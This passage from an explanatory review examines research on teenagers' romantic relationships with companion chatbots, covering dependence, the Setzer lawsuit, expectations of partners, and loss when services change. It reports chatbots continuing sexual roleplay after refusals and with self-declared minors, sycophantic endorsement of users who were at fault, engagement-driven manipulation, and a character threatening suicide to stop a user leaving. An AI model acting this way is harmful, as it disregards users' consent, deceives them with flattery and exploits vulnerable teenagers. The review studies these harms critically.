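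| Mood modification | 13 using the app to feel better |

Some of the posts describe serious trouble. One teenager skipped classes to use the app, and another reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, or nearly 13 hours a day. A third teenager had considered a character their girlfriend for months and thought about her all day. In Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, Namvarpour says the patterns suggest "more than just frequent or enthusiastic use."

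It is less clear that all six components appeared. The researchers counted attachment to a character as salience, but a person can be attached to someone without thinking about them constantly. They counted annoyance at updates as withdrawal, though people also complain when a game they like gets worse. Only five posts mentioned lingering thoughts about the app after quitting, and only five clearly described tolerance, or needing more of it. Shen and colleagues, who studied 334 Reddit entries by people of any age, don't list tolerance among the symptoms they found. Conflict has the best support, although the researchers included 18 posts that mentioned shame, which may reflect fear of mockery more than harm.

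### How their use began and why they stopped

Many of the teenagers started using Character.AI because they were struggling. Coping with stress or hardship came up in 39 posts, loneliness in 24 and mental health struggles in 13, while 10 mentioned creativity and 8 boredom. At least 224 of the 318 posts gave none of these reasons, so the counts are weaker support for the compensatory account than they first appear. People who write about a habit they regret may also be more likely to remember that it began in distress than that it began in boredom.

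The most common reason for stopping, given in 40 posts, was realizing that the app was doing harm. One teenager quit after spending a summer talking to AI without getting any closer to a real romance. In 18 posts, the writer used the app less as their social life improved, as the compensatory account predicts. One of these teenagers saw no reason to roleplay with a bot after getting a boyfriend. But 15 posts described quitting and going back, sometimes because the writer felt low again. Another 17 writers left because the company's filters had made the chats dull, which doesn't clearly favor either account.

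What helps people stop may depend on what they used the chatbot for. Shen and colleagues distinguish people absorbed in a fictional world, whom they call escapist roleplayers (125 entries), from people attached to a chatbot as if to a real friend or partner (86 entries). A romance with a character can be either kind. Among roleplayers, 18 of the 19 entries that rated a substitute, such as writing stories, drawing or another hobby, called it helpful. Making real connections helped in all four entries that mentioned it from people attached to a chatbot, but in none of the three from roleplayers. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a writing group might help a roleplayer like Mara, while Jonas, who is attached to his chatbot, might benefit more from making a friend.

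### Why the posts can't show how common dependence is

Like the larger Reddit study, this one collected posts about problems, so it can't show what is typical. If the search found posts by one in ten dependent teenagers, the 291 accounts would imply about 2,900 dependent teenagers in total, but if it found posts by only one in a thousand, they would imply about 291,000. Calculating a rate would also require the number of teenagers using the app.

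The study's percentages have a similar problem. Fifteen posts, or 4.7%, described relapse, but the other writers may have relapsed without mentioning it or may never have tried to quit. The university's headline that teenagers "are becoming" concerned implies a trend, but the study pooled more than two years of posts and did not measure change over time.

### Whether distress or dependence comes first

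*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) analyzed questionnaires that 3,843 Chinese students, with an average age of 13, completed in both the spring and autumn of 2022. Five questions measured dependence on AI, including whether the students had tried and failed to cut down and whether they felt anxious without it. The study used a cross-lagged analysis in both directions.

| Earlier measure | Later measure | Standardized β | p |
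|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | 0.104 | < 0.001 |
| Anxiety | AI dependence | 0.078 | < 0.001 |
| AI dependence | Depression | 0.018 | 0.188 |
| AI dependence | Anxiety | 0.018 | 0.191 |

Distress therefore predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. The sample was large enough to rule out all but a small harm from dependence, since the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.05 for its effect on depression. The effect of depression on later dependence was also modest. Among students who were equally dependent in the spring, those whose depression scores were a standard deviation higher would be expected to score only about 0.07 points higher on the four-point dependence scale in the autumn.

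Huang and colleagues also asked why the students used AI. Depressed students became more inclined to use it to escape problems or avoid being alone, and students with these motives became more dependent. Using it for entertainment or information did not predict dependence. This fits the compensatory account, but these motives explain little of the link between depression and dependence. The indirect effect through escape was 0.008, less than a tenth of the overall effect of depression.

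The study is often relevant to arguments about AI panic, as its title suggests, but it provides little evidence about romance. It covered AI in general, including voice assistants such as Siri, and did not measure romantic use. Feeling dependent on Siri in 2022 was a very different experience for a student from being in love with a character who writes long replies. The published questionnaire gives ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot as examples, although neither had been released at the time of the first survey, so either the wording or the dates in the paper must be partly wrong.

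Its headline figures for dependence, 17% in the spring and 24% in the autumn, are also too high. The researchers counted anyone who averaged more than 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). A student who mildly disagreed with four statements and mildly agreed with one would average 2.2 and count as dependent. Dependence involves harm as well as loss of control, and only 9% in the spring and 14% in the autumn said that AI was harming their studies or relationships, so no more than that could have met both conditions.

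### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking an experience from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave a cigarette he no longer enjoys. If chatbots can lead people who had no particular need for company to want conversations more than they enjoy them, the compensatory account is incomplete.

Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, looked for this separation in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from very cold to very eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 adults had a single conversation and answered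 questions again a month later.

On a 100-point scale, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones after the first session, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. Yet their sadness when conversations ended kept growing. By the end, people with the warmer versions were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future, by about 6 points out of 100. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had talked to the colder versions.

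Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of individual participants had come to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they called a sign of dependency forming. But according to the published profiles, wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%. If the two changes were independent, 28% would show both by chance, which is more than the 23% observed. "Wanting" here also means sadness at the end of conversations, which rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

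The comparison between versions is better evidence, because people were assigned to them at random. For every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more person developed the pattern. When the conversations were also about personal and emotional subjects, as a romance would be, it was one more in every 11. The chatbot's manner therefore affects how much people want it, whatever their needs.

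Gausen (2025) describes such patterns as "addiction-like" in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research. The paper is more cautious, suggesting that heavy use may do harm mainly by crowding out healthier activities. It also notes that very intense relationship-seeking put people off, whereas a larger dose of a drug usually increases dependence. The trial did not measure loss of control or harm to daily life, and none of its participants were minors or assigned to a romance. The trial's ten minutes a day is also far less than Jonas's three hours.

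### Design features that may feed dependence

A chatbot like Theo is always available. A human boyfriend would sometimes stop talking to Mara to sleep, do homework or talk to someone else, even when she wanted to continue. Shen and colleagues point out that endless topics and multiple chats remove the natural stopping points at which a user might notice the time. The four-week trial can't show how much this matters because it limited everyone to short daily sessions.

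The button that replaces a chatbot's reply may work like a slot machine. Unpredictable rewards tend to keep people trying, because the next attempt might succeed. If one reply in five is wonderful, a teenager will need five presses on average to get one, but sometimes she will get one on the first press, and about one time in nine she will still have none after ten. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work that lists unpredictable replies among the features that may encourage addictive use.

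Their own explanation is nearly the opposite of this. They argue that chatbots hook people by giving them exactly what they want with minimal effort, which they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon. Both explanations could be true, since a user may enjoy controlling the story as well as the suspense over each line. A company could test the slot-machine idea by hiding the button from a random half of its adult users, then comparing how long each group stays and how many in each say they stayed longer than they meant to.

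Other features reward people for coming back. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script on each app, before and after paying for a subscription, and others recorded what they saw. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day, and Linky and Paradot also gave it for turning on notifications. All five apps encouraged regular visits, for example with messages that expressed worry when the user had been away.

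Some apps tie affection to progress or payment. In Linky, Paradot and Replika, certain actions raise the user's "relationship" level, which unlocks features such as greater intimacy with the character. Linky placed its daily reward on the subscription screen, where a user collecting it would see the prices. Replika's character responds warmly when the user buys it something. A teenager who is two days from the next level has a reason to return even when she doesn't feel like talking, so the company has an incentive to keep that level slightly out of reach.

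Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that these observations show how the apps are built, but not what they do to users. The audit covered only the first stages of use and did not include Character.AI, and Replika and Nomi officially admit only adults. On either account of dependence, though, such features would matter most for someone like Jonas. If he comes back because he is lonely, a notification at midnight reaches him when he has least reason to ignore it.

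### The death of Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company that October. According to Citizen Digital's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. She also alleged that the app had caused his death.

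Moen (2026) follows the case through the court's records in *ai chatbot lawsuits*. The defendants argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred all the claims, and that the app was not a product under product liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. She held that the app could count as a product for claims about defects in it, such as its alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools. At that stage, she declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

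No court decided the question. The parties settled in principle in January 2026, on terms that are not in the court's records. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on October 12, and Garcia's side permanently dismissed the case three days later. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had been struggling with revenue as well as lawsuits. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so the settlement is not evidence for or against the claim that the chatbot caused the death.

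Calling the chatbot a cause of Sewell's death means that he would probably have lived without it. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that he had been struggling with his mental health. He may have turned to the chatbot because he was already in distress, as the compensatory account would suggest, but that would not rule out the chatbot as a cause. A chatbot can make an existing problem worse, and a death can have several causes, each of which made a difference.

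Detailed records of a single case can show what a teenager told a character, how it answered, and whether sleep and schoolwork declined before or after the chats began. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are studying court documents because conversations with chatbots are usually private. These documents may show how a relationship escalated and where someone could have intervened. But the cases reach court because they ended badly, so they can't show how often similar relationships end without harm.

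One death also cannot show whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide among teenagers. If 50 of every million teenagers died by suicide in a year, about 50 deaths would be expected among a million teenagers who used companion chatbots, even if the chatbots had no effect. Some of those who died would have been deeply involved with a character. The total would also be 50 if chatbots caused ten deaths and prevented ten others. The families of the ten who died could have good reason to blame the app, but nobody would know which teenagers it had saved.

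A company can add safeguards before settling that question. If a 14-year-old tells a character that he is thinking of ending his life, the app should stop the romantic roleplay and direct him to people who can help, whether or not the roleplay contributed to his distress.

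## Expectations of partners, sex and consent

Even if Mara puts her phone down at eleven every night, romantic roleplay could distort her expectations of a boyfriend in two ways. It could raise her comparison level, the standard against which she judges a relationship, beyond what any boyfriend can meet, so that an ordinary one like Daniel disappoints her. It could also teach her a bad romantic script, a learned expectation of who does what, and in what order, in a romantic or sexual encounter.

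### How a chatbot could raise the comparison level

The psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley introduced the comparison level in 1959, according to AURA Lab's *Social exchange theory*. Rusbult (1980), in *Commitment and Satisfaction in Romantic Associations*, expresses it as a subtraction:

satisfaction = what the relationship gives − comparison level

A relationship's value to a person is the sum of its rewards and drawbacks, each weighted by how much she cares about it. Her comparison level is the value she expects, based on her own past relationships and those of people like her.

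Suppose Daniel answers Mara warmly 7 times in 10. If she expects 6, her satisfaction is +1 and she is pleased with him. If Theo has taught her to expect 8, her satisfaction is −1 and she is disappointed, although Daniel behaves the same way.

How far Theo can raise her expectations depends on how much her experience with him counts. Suppose that people have taught her to expect 6, that Theo answers warmly every time, and that *w* is the weight she gives to Theo. Her new expectation is then

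6 × (1 − *w*) + 10 × *w* = 6 + 4*w*.

| Weight given to Theo | What Mara expects | Satisfaction with Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| 10% | 6.4 | +0.6 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 8.0 | −1.0 |

In this example, Daniel disappoints her only if Theo counts for more than a quarter of her experience. Nobody knows the real weight, and it would be hard to measure. Rusbult did not try to measure the comparison level, because most people can't separate what a relationship gives them from what they expect in general.

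A chatbot could also weaken a relationship without raising anyone's standards. In Rusbult's model, people are more committed the more they get from a relationship and the more they have invested in it. They are less committed when their best alternative, which can include being alone, is more appealing. If Theo makes evenings without Daniel pleasant, Mara may become less committed to Daniel even if she is just as satisfied with him.

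### How acting out a romance could teach a script

A script for a first kiss might be that he walks her home, they linger at the door, he leans in, and she decides. Teenagers learn such scripts from films and friends. Roleplay might teach them to Mara more firmly because she writes half of each scene. If Theo sulks whenever she mentions another boy, and the story treats his sulking as devotion, she may practice reassuring him dozens of times. She might then take a jealous message from Daniel as a sign of love, even if she expects no more warmth from him than before.

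Roleplay can also loosen scripts. Mara can just as easily write a story in which the girl leans in first. *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark* examines posts by Chinese women on the website Douban. Some used AI companions to try out ways of talking to a partner and rethink the roles of men and women in a couple. About 10% of the users stressed that the conversations were confidential and under their control, which let them experiment away from pressures such as the stigma of being single.

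### The argument in four premises

The worry about standards can be set out as an argument:

1. Chatbots are more agreeable than people.
2. Teenagers learn standards for partners from chatbots.
3. They apply those standards to people.
4. Their relationships suffer as a result.

Ha and colleagues raise a similar concern, which they call "maladaptive relational learning." According to Arizona State University, they argue that young people who are used to immediate replies and constant validation may come to expect the same from friends and partners. Over time, this could make them more vulnerable to rejection and dating violence. This is still a hypothesis, and they call for research on how AI affects adolescents over time.

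### Whether chatbots are more agreeable than people

In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied companion chatbots' messages directly instead of asking users about them. They gathered more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots users posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, and used software to score each message for emotions such as joy, anger and love.

The chatbots expressed more joy and optimism than their users, and less anger and disgust, but no more love. The emotions in their replies also followed those in the user's messages, which the researchers call mirroring. When a user's message scored one point higher on joy, the reply's joy score was 0.33 points higher on average. For anger, the increase was only 0.11 points.

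A chatbot can mirror a user without agreeing with them, as when it answers anger with anger and the two quarrel. The study also didn't compare chatbots with people. Friends who text each other probably match moods too, so the results don't show that chatbots do this more than people do.

The researchers measured how similar each reply's emotions were to the user's and tested whether the average similarity, 0.46, was above zero. This test is nearly meaningless because the emotion scores are never negative, so the similarity can't be either, and almost any set of messages would pass. A better test compared real conversations with randomly paired messages, and the emotions matched more closely in the real conversations.

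Users had also chosen which moments to share, often because those moments were sensational. The typical screenshot showed about five messages, and the models are now several years old. The study is therefore better evidence of what companion chatbots could do than of how they typically behaved.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 general-purpose models with human advisers. In response to questions from people seeking advice, the models endorsed the users' actions about 50% more than the human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. The models said that the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases. The human rate was zero because the researchers had picked only posts where users blamed the writer, but 51% is still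 high.

These models weren't playing boyfriends, but Grohol writes that a romantic chatbot can also consistently affirm its user and avoid the conflicts and competing needs of human couples.

However, approval is different from consideration. *The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships* points out that users often describe AI companions as free from conflict, but that this reflects their perceptions and isn't true of every system. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romance with an AI. One man told his companion that a classmate had bullied him, and it replied that it wasn't interested in talking about that. So the first premise is mostly right about approval, but chatbots don't always give users what they want.

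### Whether people apply a chatbot's standard to partners

For *The Imitation of Intimacy*, Masterson, Ye and colleagues (2026) surveyed 150 American adults: 50 in a relationship with a chatbot, 50 with a partner they saw in person and 50 with a long-distance partner. The type of partner did not significantly predict satisfaction, though one might expect chatbot users to be more satisfied if chatbots set a higher standard than people do. Intimacy, which included confiding and feeling understood, averaged 5.70 out of 7 with chatbots, lower than the 6.18 for partners seen in person and 6.16 for long-distance partners.

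The researchers conclude that digital bonds can be about as satisfying as human partnerships, but their analysis compared people who reported equal intimacy. Intimacy strongly predicted satisfaction (β = 0.56), and chatbot users had less of it. That difference alone would correspond to satisfaction about 0.3 standard deviations lower among chatbot users. With only 50 people in each group, the study could also easily miss a moderate difference. The groups may also differ from what the researchers intended, because both human groups averaged more than 21 months in their relationships despite an upper limit of 18 months.

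Each participant rated only one kind of partner, so the survey can't show whether a chatbot changes what someone expects from a human partner. For these adults, chatbots did not set an especially high standard of intimacy.

For *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, 15% of whom often chatted with a romantic AI companion. Among frequent users, 60% wished their partner behaved more like the AI, and 68% wished conversations with their partner were more like those with the AI. The report's summary gives lower figures of 50% and 56% for users of romantic companions, perhaps because those figures include less frequent users.

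Many users evidently do compare the two, but they may not think less of their partners as a result. Someone can wish her boyfriend cooked like a chef without holding it against him that he doesn't. The survey also didn't measure how many people wish their partner were more like their best friend or a film character, so it is hard to tell whether 60% is unusual.

There is even less evidence about teenagers. None of the studies described here measured what teenagers expected of a partner before and after months of roleplay. The closest finding comes from Tukachinsky and Dorros, who linked stronger crushes on media figures to idealized beliefs about love. In the Reddit study by Namvarpour and colleagues, one user, probably a teenager, wrote that the chatbot provided most of what they wanted and that it was now harder for real people to meet their expectations. This account fits the second and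 third premises, but it is only one person's view of what caused the change.

### Whether people keep separate standards

People may judge chatbots and partners by different standards. Mara doesn't expect Daniel to be as pleased to see her as her dog is, and she knows that a chatbot like Theo is never busy or unwell. If she judges Theo and Daniel separately, the weight in the calculation above is zero, and Theo's charm doesn't change what she expects of Daniel.

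There is some evidence that people judge virtual characters and real people differently. In an experiment reported in *Character style and relational judgments in human–AI romance* (Niu, She and colleagues, 2026), 134 people aged 17 to 24 watched 30-second introductions by an anime character, a cartoon character, a lifelike avatar and a real person. They trusted the real person most and rated that person higher for commitment than the cartoon character or the lifelike avatar, though not significantly higher than the anime character. But women felt especially close to the anime man, and men felt more passion for the lifelike avatar.

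The experiment included only one real man and one real woman, so the results may partly reflect those two people. It also measured first impressions and doesn't show whether a long romance with a character changes how someone judges a real partner.

Some users lower their expectations of the AI instead. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) describes Chinese women with an AI boyfriend on the app Soul. When he forgot who they were, some stopped treating him as a real connection and began to treat him as a source of practical support. The study also found an "ideal partner effect," in which the AI's attentiveness raised women's standards for men or made dating seem less important. Perhaps the same person can have both reactions.

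One man whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed had come to want a partner who was "a little more obedient" and accepted him unconditionally, as his AI did. He knew this was unrealistic but couldn't help wishing for it. A woman in the study said her standards had risen slightly, but that continuing to see people as well as the AI reminded her of what people can realistically do.

Her remark suggests a reason to worry about teenagers in particular. An adult who has had three long relationships has plenty of human experience to compare with a chatbot. If Mara has spent 200 evenings with Theo and 10 with Daniel, Theo may influence her expectations more. But her friends' relationships can also shape her standards, so it matters whether she still hears about their boyfriends.

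### Whether relationships suffer

Willoughby and colleagues compared the 9% of their sample who often both chatted and roleplayed with a romantic AI to the rest. The table shows the estimated chance that someone in each group had a high-quality relationship, adjusted for age, sex, education and other characteristics.

| High quality in | Frequent AI users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 56.9% | 49.3% |
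| Stability | 28.2% | 42.4% |
| Communication | 73.9% | 82.4% |

A raised comparison level should make people less satisfied with their partners, but frequent users were more satisfied, though only with physical intimacy. The lower stability of their relationships fits Rusbult's account of alternatives better, since people may be more willing to leave a partner if they have an AI companion. But people in unstable relationships may also be more likely to look for an AI companion. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which came first, although they wrote in a summary heading that these companions "decrease the stability of real-life relationships."

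An agreeable chatbot could also harm a relationship without affecting anyone's standards for a partner. In a second part of their research, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that took their side or to one that did not. On a seven-point scale, people with the agreeable chatbot were about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to make amends, for example by apologizing. Yet they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

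This is good evidence about how a chatbot's agreement affects people in a single conversation, and it applies directly to Mara asking Theo who was right in her fight with Daniel. However, the participants did not talk to a romantic character, and the study measured what they intended to do, not whether they apologized. It also compared the agreeable chatbot with one that pushed back, so it doesn't show that talking to an agreeable chatbot is worse than talking to nobody.

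Constant validation might also affect how much users give to others. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study felt she had become less able to comfort people after getting used to a chatbot that comforted her. Talayeh Aledavood of Aalto University argues that unfailing support from an AI "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships." In Rusbult's terms, this higher cost would make a relationship feel less rewarding even if the user's comparison level stayed the same.

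### When higher standards help

Becoming harder to please can be good. Suppose that Elif expects warmth only 3 times in 10 and is content with a boyfriend who is warm 4 times in 10 and mocks her the rest of the time. If a chatbot that is always warm makes up a quarter of her experience, her expectation rises to 4.75 and she becomes dissatisfied with him. A survey would record this as harm to her relationship, but she may be better off without him.

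Chen and Hiniker found people whose standards had risen in this way. One woman's former boyfriend "would not listen at all," and talking to an AI made her realize she wanted someone who listened. Another had roleplayed with a possessive character and decided to avoid possessive men.

The same users sometimes also drew less useful lessons. The woman who had learned to avoid possessive men also said her character, a chief executive with a mansion and a sports car, had made her think it might be easy to find a multimillionaire. The man who wanted a more obedient partner had also realized he needed someone who could comfort him, which his mother could not do.

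A reasonable test of an expectation is whether the user would hold herself to it. Mara can fairly expect Daniel to listen when she is upset, because she can do the same for him. But it would be unfair to expect him to answer within seconds at two in the morning, since she wouldn't do that for him every night.

A chatbot romance may also lead someone to ask for less from people. One woman in the study felt that she had already experienced an ideal relationship with her AI and could now accept a marriage without love if her family arranged one. She hadn't lowered her standard for romance, but she no longer needed a husband to meet it. The argument in four premises doesn't cover this possibility.

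Chen and Hiniker's participants were volunteers aged 18 to 26 who described how they thought they had changed. Their accounts show that standards can shift in several directions, but not which direction is most common. Younger teenagers may react differently.

### Sexual content and ignored refusals

Some of the clearest complaints in Namvarpour and colleagues' study are about chatbots ignoring what users wanted. One user had set up a character as a parent, but the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. Others asked for comfort and received sexual advances. When one user told a character to stop, it replied that it would continue. Another user said they were underage, and the character carried on with sexual language and unwanted touching in the story.

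Chatbots also overrode users' choices about gender and orientation. One user's female character was interested only in women, but a male character still pursued her. Another user had specified a character's gender and pronouns, but the chatbot kept describing a body that didn't match. Some users had to edit the chatbot's messages to restore the story they had asked for.

The researchers put 801 of the 3,930 posts in the category that includes these complaints. The category also covers romantic advances and gender stereotypes, and the researchers had searched for posts about problems, so it does not follow that a fifth of teenage users have had such an experience.

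One possible explanation is that language models learn from love stories, in which a refusal often leads to a kiss. "No" can also mean different things in roleplay. If Mara's duchess tells a rival to leave her alone, Mara may want him to argue. If Mara herself wants the scene to end, she may use the same words but need the chatbot to stop. An app should treat an unclear refusal as a real one, especially with a minor, and offer a way to stop outside the story. This ambiguity doesn't arise when a user states their age.

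Sending sexual messages to a minor who has refused them is wrong whether or not it changes what she expects from a partner. Namvarpour and colleagues also worry that it teaches teenagers that consent is negotiable. The posts can't show whether it does, because the users who complained had recognized that the chatbot was ignoring their refusal, and a teenager who took its behavior as normal would have had less reason to write about it.

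Roleplay could also teach users to ignore other people's refusals. Chu and colleagues studied how chatbots responded to messages that a moderation tool had flagged as strongly sexual or violent. Users had usually introduced this content. The chatbots played along about 60% to 70% of the time and refused or deflected less than 10% of the time. These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the replies, and it agreed with human judges on only 61% of a sample. Still, a boy who presses on in such a story will rarely be refused, and if he is, he can often replace the chatbot's reply with a new one. Doing the same with a real girl could be assault. It is unknown whether any teenagers carry this habit into real relationships.

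Tests with accounts that pose as minors avoid the problem of unverified ages. Stuff's *Teens increasingly turning to AI companions* (2025) describes user testing in which a companion would take part in sexual roleplay with an account explicitly modeled on a 14-year-old. Such a test shows that an app can fail, but not how often. If an app correctly refused 95% of the time, someone who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of seeing at least one failure, so safety organizations should report how many attempts they made. Even a 5% failure rate would be too high for an app that teenagers use every night. Companies' rules against sexual content don't show that their chatbots follow them.

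### How far research on pornography applies

Willoughby and colleagues expect AI companions to affect relationships in some of the ways pornography does. They cite two decades of research linking regular pornography use to unrealistic expectations about sex, frustration with a partner and thoughts of leaving. The comparison is fair in one respect, because both pornographic videos and compliant chatbots can present sex in which the partner is always willing and nobody has to ask.

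But Mara helps to write the script, while a viewer only watches one that other people wrote. She could practice a harmful script more actively than any viewer, or write a scene in which Theo asks before he kisses her and stops when she hesitates. Unlike a video, the chatbot responds to her and can continue a scene after she refuses, which makes some chatbot scenes closer to harassment than to pornography.

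Much romantic roleplay is also about affection, and findings about sexual satisfaction say little about whether Daniel will seem slow to answer a text.

Much of the pornography research that Willoughby and colleagues cite concerns couples and marriages, not 14-year-olds who have never kissed anyone. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, since people may watch more pornography because they are already dissatisfied.

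The influences of chatbots and pornography are also hard to separate. In *Secret Soulmates*, frequent AI users also watched more pornography than other people. If a survey found that teenagers who roleplay have unrealistic ideas about sex, pornography might be the reason. Yet the adults who used AI companions most were more satisfied with physical intimacy in their relationships, the opposite of what one would expect from the comparison with pornography.

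## When the relationship ends, and whether minors should be barred

Mara could end her romance with Theo by quitting. It could also end without her choosing it, if the company changed the language model so that Theo wrote differently, if the service closed, or if the company barred everyone under 18, by choice or because a law required it.

| Ending | Who decides | What remains of Theo | Whether he could return |
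|---|---|---|---|
| Mara quits | Mara | Everything, unless she deletes it | Whenever she reinstalls the app |
| The model changes | The company | His name, description and notes, but not his manner | If the company restores the old model |
| The service closes | The company or its creditors | Whatever she has copied | Only as a copy on another app |
| The app bars minors | The company or lawmakers | Perhaps a locked account | When she turns 18, if the app still exists |

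### When a television character disappears

Researchers studied the end of one-sided bonds long before companion chatbots existed. In *Parasocial breakups*, Cohen (2003) developed a questionnaire asking television viewers how they would feel if they lost a favorite character. Women had stronger bonds with characters than men did, but both expected similar reactions to losing them. Teenagers expected to be more upset than adults did. In a follow-up, *Parasocial break-up from favorite television characters* (2004), viewers with an anxious attachment style expected the worst reactions.

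These viewers were predicting their feelings, and people can be poor judges of how much a loss will hurt. Teenagers may suffer more, or they may only expect to. *When good friends say goodbye* avoided this problem by surveying 279 students after the last episode of *Friends*. The strength of a student's bond with a favorite character predicted distress better than anything else the researchers measured.

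Strong bonds probably make losing a chatbot more painful too. But a *Friends* fan can rewatch the old episodes and mourn with millions of other viewers. Mara can reread her chats if she still has them, but Theo won't answer, and she may have told nobody that he existed.

### When the character changes

In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay. Users described their companions as "cold," "hollow" and "lobotomized," according to *"Death" of a Chatbot*. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that moderators of Replika's Reddit forum pinned suicide hotlines, and that the backlash contributed to the company restoring the feature for existing users. The hotlines show that the moderators were worried, but not how many users were in danger. These accounts are not specifically about teenagers.

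A user can easily mistake a new filter for rejection. Suppose Theo, Mara's chatbot boyfriend, has always welcomed a hug, and one morning he changes the subject. Mara may know that the company has updated the software, but his replies still read as if he no longer wants to touch her.

In Namvarpour and colleagues' study of Reddit posts, some users, probably teenagers, describe losses of this kind. One said that a character was dead to them after an update changed its personality. Another kept reminding a character of their history, but it kept forgetting. A third compared an update to an unwanted breakup. The researchers also point to August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o from the usual menu. After users who had become attached to GPT-4o's personality protested, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

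Not knowing whether the change is permanent may prolong users' distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot*, a study from the MIT Media Lab, collected posts from five Reddit forums about chatbots and examined about 800 of them closely. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the software that ran it. They described it as trapped behind the company's safety system and tried to rescue it by changing settings or moving old chats to another service. One user who kept doing this wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain." The study describes the experience as an ambiguous loss because the companion is neither fully present nor clearly gone.

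The researchers report more than 80,000 posts about endings on these forums, but that count is probably too high. They used a language model to find the posts, and in a test on a sample of 500, 27 of the 68 posts it flagged were not about endings. If it was wrong equally often in the full collection, the true number is closer to 50,000. That is still a lot of posts, though it doesn't show what share of users grieve.

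### When the service goes down or closes

Even a brief separation, such as an outage, can distress some users. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. Another couldn't bear to wait and built a substitute with an AI coding tool. These reactions resemble separation distress, a sign of attachment, although people can also panic when they lose a calming habit.

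The companion app Soulmate closed in 2023. Its users learned a few days in advance that it was in trouble, which gave them time to say goodbye. Banks noticed their discussions online and asked 58 of them open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most experienced the loss as a metaphorical or literal death. Many planned for it with their companions, and most coped by saving the companion's persona to recreate it elsewhere.

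In a Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, Banks recalled Soulmate users saying something like "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are." According to Syracuse University, a few were merely disappointed, while others were deeply distraught and turned to one another for support. Banks recruited them through a forum for Soulmate users, so people who weren't upset and just switched to another app were less likely to take part. The study also doesn't show how long the grief lasted or how teenagers would have reacted.

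Copying a companion may comfort some users but remind others of what is missing. Mara could paste Theo's description and notes into another app, but a different model would write his lines. One user in the Reddit study thought a character recreated on another service would not feel like the same companion. Another copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters.

### When the user wants to leave

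People who end the relationship themselves seem to cope better. *"Death" of a Chatbot* found that they wrote more about closure and tried less often to get the companion back. One agreed on rules with a different, non-romantic AI assistant, including "no 'one last message'" and no replacement character. Another realized with a companion's help that they were transgender, came out in ordinary life, and left because they no longer wanted to hide in a digital space.

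The study's own summary table conflicts with this finding. It lists repeated attempts to fix the loss as the usual response to nearly every kind of ending, including endings users chose. The researchers' discussion of the posts is more detailed, and its conclusion is plausible, but having control may not be what helped. People tend to quit when they are ready, just as someone who leaves a boyfriend has often done some of her grieving beforehand. If Mara's parents persuaded her to press delete before she was ready, she might feel no better than if the company had done it.

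Some companions also make it harder to leave. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romance with an AI. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats, which they chose in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation. Six of the relationships had ended.

One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her second-guess the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, it told her it had missed her. Another woman tried to leave a possessive character on Character.AI, and it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew the character wasn't real, but the threat left her scared to try another AI relationship.

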